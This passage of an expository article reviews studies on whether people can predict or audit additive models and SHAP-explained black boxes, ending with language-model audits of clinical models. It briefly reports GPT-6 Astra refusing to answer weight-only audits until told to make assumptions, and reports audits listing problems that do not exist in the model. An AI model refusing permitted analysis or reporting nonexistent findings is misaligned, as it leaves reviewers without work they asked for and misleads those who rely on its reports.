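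The same difficulty could affect an EBM for yes-or-no outcomes, but Dervovic and colleagues tested only models with straight-line effects and suggest testing curved effects next. Software could do the conversion and show each applicant the new probability, but then people would be running the model rather than predicting its output.

### Curves, trees and bars for a black box

People can also use curves to predict a black box. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) compared additive curves with trees as explanations of the same kind of model. The trees tended to match the black box more closely because they can represent interactions, but machine learning practitioners did better on various tasks with the curves.

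How well people can predict a model from its curves also depends on how the curves are drawn. Tan and colleagues fitted curves directly to a neural network's predictions of loan scores, and the curves matched those predictions with a root-mean-square error of 1.74 points. When they drew the curves by averaging SHAP scores at each value of an input, the error was 4.83 points, so even a person who read those curves perfectly would predict the network badly.

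*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) tested LIME and SHAP on 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science. A neural network sorted Boston homes into three price classes using five inputs. In a trial run, participants relied on their own ideas about inputs such as the crime rate, so the researchers renamed the inputs F1 to F5.

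Participants studied three explained examples, then predicted the network's output for two new homes, both of which it had put in the wrong class. Next, the researchers showed them explanations of other homes near the border between two classes, including some that the network had misclassified, and asked about the same two homes again. These are the shares of correct predictions:

| | LIME | SHAP |
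|---|---|---|
| After three examples | 20 of 48 (42%) | 15 of 44 (34%) |
| After the additional examples | 31 of 48 (65%) | 23 of 44 (52%) |

Random guessing among the three classes would give 33%, so people with SHAP did no better than chance at first. Many of them named the home's true class instead of the network's wrong answer. The additional examples probably helped, but some of the improvement may come from seeing the same homes twice. No group went without explanations or used a readable model, so the study can't show whether either would have been better.

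Several participants complained about the SHAP charts. The scale changed from chart to chart, so a long bar could stand for a small effect. Jalali and colleagues recommend keeping the scale fixed and showing examples from both sides of the boundary between classes.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from how precise an answer people had to give. In the apartment study, people had to predict a price, and the visible formula helped because they could calculate it with two multiplications. Bell and colleagues asked only for one of two classes, which people could often guess from a general idea of which inputs matter. Dervovic and colleagues also asked for a number, but the link function made it hard to calculate.

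The number of terms also matters. Seeing all eight coefficients did not help people predict what the apartment model would do, and longer explanations made predictions worse in the bird study. How many terms people can handle probably depends on the task, since picking out familiar attributes from a list takes less effort than multiplying eight numbers.

The display can affect how well people predict a model, even when the underlying effects are similar. In the small test on bike rentals, people did better with regional curves than with a curve and heatmaps, so an EBM with many pair surfaces could be hard to predict.

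None of these experiments compared an EBM's curves with SHAP scores for an ensemble. Some recent papers test simulation on language models instead. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, compares feature attributions put into words with the models' own accounts of their reasoning.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) uses a computer in place of a human reader, turning each set of explanations into a predictor and measuring how well it predicts the true outcome. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, an additive model 0.900 and the predictor built from SHAP scores 0.895. The paper presents these small gaps as support for keeping the black box and explaining it, but the SHAP predictor kept none of the black box's advantage over the additive model. On these datasets, even a reader who used the SHAP scores as effectively as the computer did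 would have predicted outcomes no better than one who read the additive model's curves.

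## Whether people find faults in the model as a whole

A reviewer who checks a model before a hospital or bank uses it looks for a pattern that would make predictions wrong for a whole group of people, rather than deciding whether to accept a single prediction. As the asthma case showed, comparing predictions with past outcomes may not reveal such a pattern, so the reviewer also needs to know how the records came about and what the model is for.

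One person rarely knows all of that. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* and found that people who build, try to break or use models often have to compare their ideas of how a model works. Researchers seldom test how well these comparisons work. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* that most evaluations of explanations measure understanding, trust and performance. A person can score well on all three without ever having seen a faulty model.

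### Three faults in one model

Suppose a lender trains a model on 10,000 people to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The reviewer sees either the curves of an additive model or, for a boosted ensemble, a plot for each input with one dot per person, placed by its SHAP score. The data contain three faults:

| Fault | Cause | Additive curve | Plot of SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked outcome | Someone replaced 240 missing ages, all of high earners, with the average age of 38 | A narrow spike at 38 | A column of dots at 38, well above those at 37 and 39 |
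| Wrong relationship | One office recorded monthly salaries as annual ones for people with doctorates | A rise up to a master's degree, then a drop | Low dots for doctorates, perhaps only at that office |
| Gap in the data | Only five people are over 85, and four of them have high incomes | A jump at 85, then a flat line | Five dots by themselves at the right edge |

The spike can be large. If the data already included 250 people aged 38, of whom 80 were high earners, the share of high earners at that age would rise from 32% to 65%. The model would then overestimate the incomes of real 38-year-olds.

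The SHAP plot shows the gap more clearly because the reader can count the dots, while a curve looks equally well supported everywhere unless the software also shows how many people each part is based on. The salary error is harder to see in both. An additive model without a surface for education and office shows only an average drop across all offices. An ensemble may learn that the drop occurs in only one office, but the reader has to color the dots by office to see this. Neither display marks faults, so the reader still has to question why 38-year-olds appear so rich.

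### Data scientists and planted problems

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists ask such questions. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built similar problems into a task with American census data on income and watched 11 other data scientists explore a model. Six had an additive model from the InterpretML package, and five had SHAP plots for a boosted ensemble. The models were almost equally accurate, at 90.7% and 90.4%.

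The researchers asked about each problem in turn and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any wish for more tests:

| Problem | What there was to notice | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | An age of 38 for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Education recorded both as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
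| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | A model from 1994 may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Twenty misclassified people can't show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

People can think of the last two problems using general judgment, without a graph. The first four appeared in the data and the plots, but participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 chances (25%), even though the questions pointed to the affected inputs. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

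Some participants saw the oddity but found reasons to accept it. One noticed that the additive curve peaked at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another, who had SHAP plots, ran a statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with SHAP, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. The test could not have exposed the problem, because it used the same altered ages as the model.

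Kaur and colleagues don't report how many problems each group found, and groups of five and six would be too small to compare. Their follow-up survey showed 197 participants static images of the same plots. Half got plots with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most.

This survey was close to the experiment that the pneumonia researchers never ran, but it tested data scientists instead of doctors. People with additive curves read their plots more accurately than people with SHAP charts, felt more confident that they understood them and found the task less demanding. When the names were rearranged for both groups, people with additive curves also had less confidence in the model. But few people in any group said that something might be wrong with the data or the model, and the number who did was not significantly different between groups. Because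 so few did, the survey could have missed a moderate difference. It therefore supports the claim that additive curves are easier to read, but does not show that their readers catch more faults.

About two-thirds of the participants rated the model as more ready than not for deployment, although most didn't understand the plots. Depending on the type of plot, 2% to 6% of people could accurately explain the score shown on its axis, and about half had no correct idea of what it meant. Many thought it was the model's prediction or the person's true income class. People with more experience in machine learning read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model. However, one participant with only two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs.

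Three of the researchers had helped develop InterpretML, so they had a stake in the good results for additive curves. The study also compared whole packages, each with its own layout and labels, so SHAP scores might have been as easy to read in a better chart.

### A group with no tool

Four years later, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added a group that had no tool for interpreting the model. The 119 practitioners worked with the same census data, including the false ages of 38 and the duplicated education input. They answered five multiple-choice questions, such as which age range was most likely to have a high income:

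| What people had | People | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 25 | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
| Additive curves | 24 | 44% | 3.9 minutes |
| SHAP plots | 25 | 42% | 4.6 minutes |
| Interactive dashboard for the additive model | 22 | 41% | 3.3 minutes |
| Interactive dashboard with SHAP | 23 | 42% | 4.6 minutes |

People without a tool had a boosted ensemble and some hints, but had to find or write the code for most graphs themselves. They did significantly better than every other group. The two-point difference between additive curves and SHAP plots could easily be due to chance, so the advantage of curves in the 2020 survey did not clearly reappear.

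Kaur and colleagues argue that a finished chart tempts people to settle for the first plausible answer. Each question included a wrong option that looked right at a glance, to reveal this habit. But the group without a tool also worked four to six times as long, and nobody tested whether people with curves would have done as well if they had spent 20 minutes on them. The questions also measured understanding more than fault-finding. Across all groups, people who answered more questions correctly tended to be more suspicious that the data contained errors, though the correlation was modest (0.30).

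These results weaken the argument that people will check a model because they can read it. The researchers who found the asthma pattern had years of work behind them and a reason to look for faults, whereas a practitioner who spends four minutes with the same curves may find them reassuring.

### Doctors who read and edit curves

Doctors have the medical knowledge to notice a wrong curve. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, asked 12 doctors at a German university hospital to review parts of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The full model had 34 curves and 34 two-input surfaces. The researchers showed the doctors four of each, half of them chosen because they contradicted medical knowledge.

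For each graph, the doctors judged a few statements, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30. They were right 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so we would expect this score if they knew about two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. They typically felt "certain" they had understood a graph. Complicated shapes, outliers, weak effects and steps of uneven width made the graphs harder to read.

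The doctors then had to decide whether each graph should stay in the model, and they disagreed about which graphs contradicted medical knowledge. This decision is closer to finding a fault than the reading questions were. The statements told the doctors where to look, whereas a real reviewer has to spot the dip at a breathing rate of 35 without help and decide whether it matters. Reviewing all 68 graphs would also take much longer than reviewing eight.

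GAM Changer, a program for editing additive models, lets a reviewer act on such a decision. The reviewer selects part of a curve and can flatten it, smooth it, force it to rise steadily or delete its effect. The program immediately shows which patients the change affects and how it alters accuracy. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes how two doctors on the paper's own team used it with the researchers.

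One of the models predicts from 90 inputs whether a child will be treated for sepsis. The doctor who edited it found several patterns with no medical explanation:

- The predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F, although 95°F is no safer. The doctor drew a straight line across the peak.
- Risk fell when blood pressure was very low, which should be a warning sign. Only 19 of 5,000 children had readings more than 20 points below normal for their age, and many of those were probably errors. The doctor raised the curve there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed case of sepsis.
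- Risk went up and down as the breathing rate rose. The doctor made the curve rise steadily but kept its long flat stretch, since moderately fast breathing is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who rarely need treatment for sepsis.

The team also removed the asthma effect from the pneumonia model and raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had been similar to that of people 30 years younger. The second change affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and lowered accuracy by 0.04 percentage points.

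A small loss like this doesn't show whether an edit was right. A mistaken edit can make the model fit the records slightly worse, but so will an edit that makes a curve safer if good care lowered the death rate in those records. Wang and colleagues did not plant any faults, so nobody knows how many the doctors missed or how many harmless patterns they changed. Some of the dips may also have come from the fitting method, since equally accurate additive models can have different curves.

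A separate study with seven data scientists has the same limits. All of them already used additive models at work, and the researchers recruited them through the InterpretML package's website. Each spent about an hour using GAM Changer to edit a model of loan repayment. They rated the tool 6.1 out of 7 for ease of use and 7 for enjoyment, but these ratings don't measure how well the participants found faults.

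Their edits show that it can be hard to agree on what counts as a fault. The model gave applicants with no debt a lower chance of repaying than applicants with a little debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five changed the pattern anyway, one because other inputs already covered experience and the other because they thought a lender shouldn't punish people for having no debt. A third kept it, and a fourth would have asked a finance expert first. One participant worried that with such a program, "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

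Neither the doctors nor these data scientists were compared with a group that used SHAP plots. Their work shows that experts can read additive curves, find patterns they distrust and change them, but experts with good plots of an ensemble might have distrusted the same patterns.

### When a language model does the checking

If people overlook faults because reading a model takes time, a language model might read it for them. In 2023 Lengerich and colleagues gave a language model the graphs of an EBM, and it described them, pointed out surprising effects and suggested repairs. Liu and Yang (2026) note in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* that Lengerich and colleagues did not test whether the surprising effects held in new patients.

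Liu and Yang planted known flaws instead, which is an established way to test explanation methods. They used records from a trial of stroke treatments to train a logistic regression, an EBM, a boosted ensemble and a neural network for each of two outcomes. On later patients, the AUCs of all eight models lay between 0.789 and 0.794, so the readable models lost no accuracy on these noisy data. The researchers then made three flawed copies of each model:

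- One copy predicted too low a risk for a subgroup, for example by giving patients a 27% risk of death where the original gave 50%.
- Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, such as age.
- The third had an abrupt step in risk at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could write code to send made-up patients to a model and get predictions back, but it could not see inside the model. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of flawed models (96%) and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses were on the same logistic regression, which had the smallest of the reversed effects.

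In this test, GPT-6 Astra was given only the models' predictions, so an EBM was as much a black box to it as a neural network. This rate can't be compared with the 25% in the study of data scientists, because the flaws were different and GPT-6 Astra was told which three kinds of problem to look for. A script written by researchers who knew the kinds of flaw found all 24.

False alarms were common. The audits produced 1,132 reports of problems. A program could check 1,089 of them, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to pass or affected only some patients. But 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model at all. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. The first problem listed passed the check in only six of these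 audits, so a reviewer can't assume that the top item is serious.

The EBMs received the most reports, an average of 22.5 per audit, compared with 19 for the boosted ensembles and 1.5 for the logistic regressions. GPT-6 Astra reported many small steps in the predictions of the EBMs and boosted ensembles as problems. A doctor looking at an EBM's jagged curves has to sort through the same steps.

In six audits, Liu and Yang also let the language model see the weights of two neural networks. Neither network had a planted flaw, so these audits can't show how often it detects flaws when the weights are visible. In an earlier experiment, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), they trained a small network on simulated patient records that omitted many deaths among women farmers over 65. GPT-6 Astra found the affected group in all three audits with visible weights and in all three with predictions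 only. On an unbiased version of the network, it raised one false alarm with visible weights and none without. Six audits of one flawed network are too few for a firm comparison, and a list of 209 weights isn't a readable model.

Being able to run code mattered more than having access to the weights. When GPT-6 Astra had only the weights in its instructions and could not run code, it refused to answer in all three audits. After the researchers told it to make reasonable assumptions, it found the group in two of the three. Liu and Yang also describe a 2026 study by Nusrat and Nusrat, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights of small networks for planning radiotherapy and named the planted flaw in 16 of 18. It had more trouble recognizing when a network had no flaw.

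In the stroke study, GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model it audited. On average, these formulas explained 97.6% of the variance in the models' outputs, slightly more than the 95.9% for formulas an analyst had fitted. But they had a median of 128 terms, three times as many as the analyst's, so a doctor would still have a lot to read.

The language model also listed 601 medically unexpected relationships in the unflawed models. Only 11% held up in later patients, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs. Some of the others may be real effects too weak to confirm, but most were probably noise that the models had learned. This gives doctors some reason to distrust a surprising bump in a curve, as the sepsis doctor did. But a reviewer who reports every surprise will mostly report noise, so someone with medical knowledge still has to pick out the few surprises that could harm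 patients.
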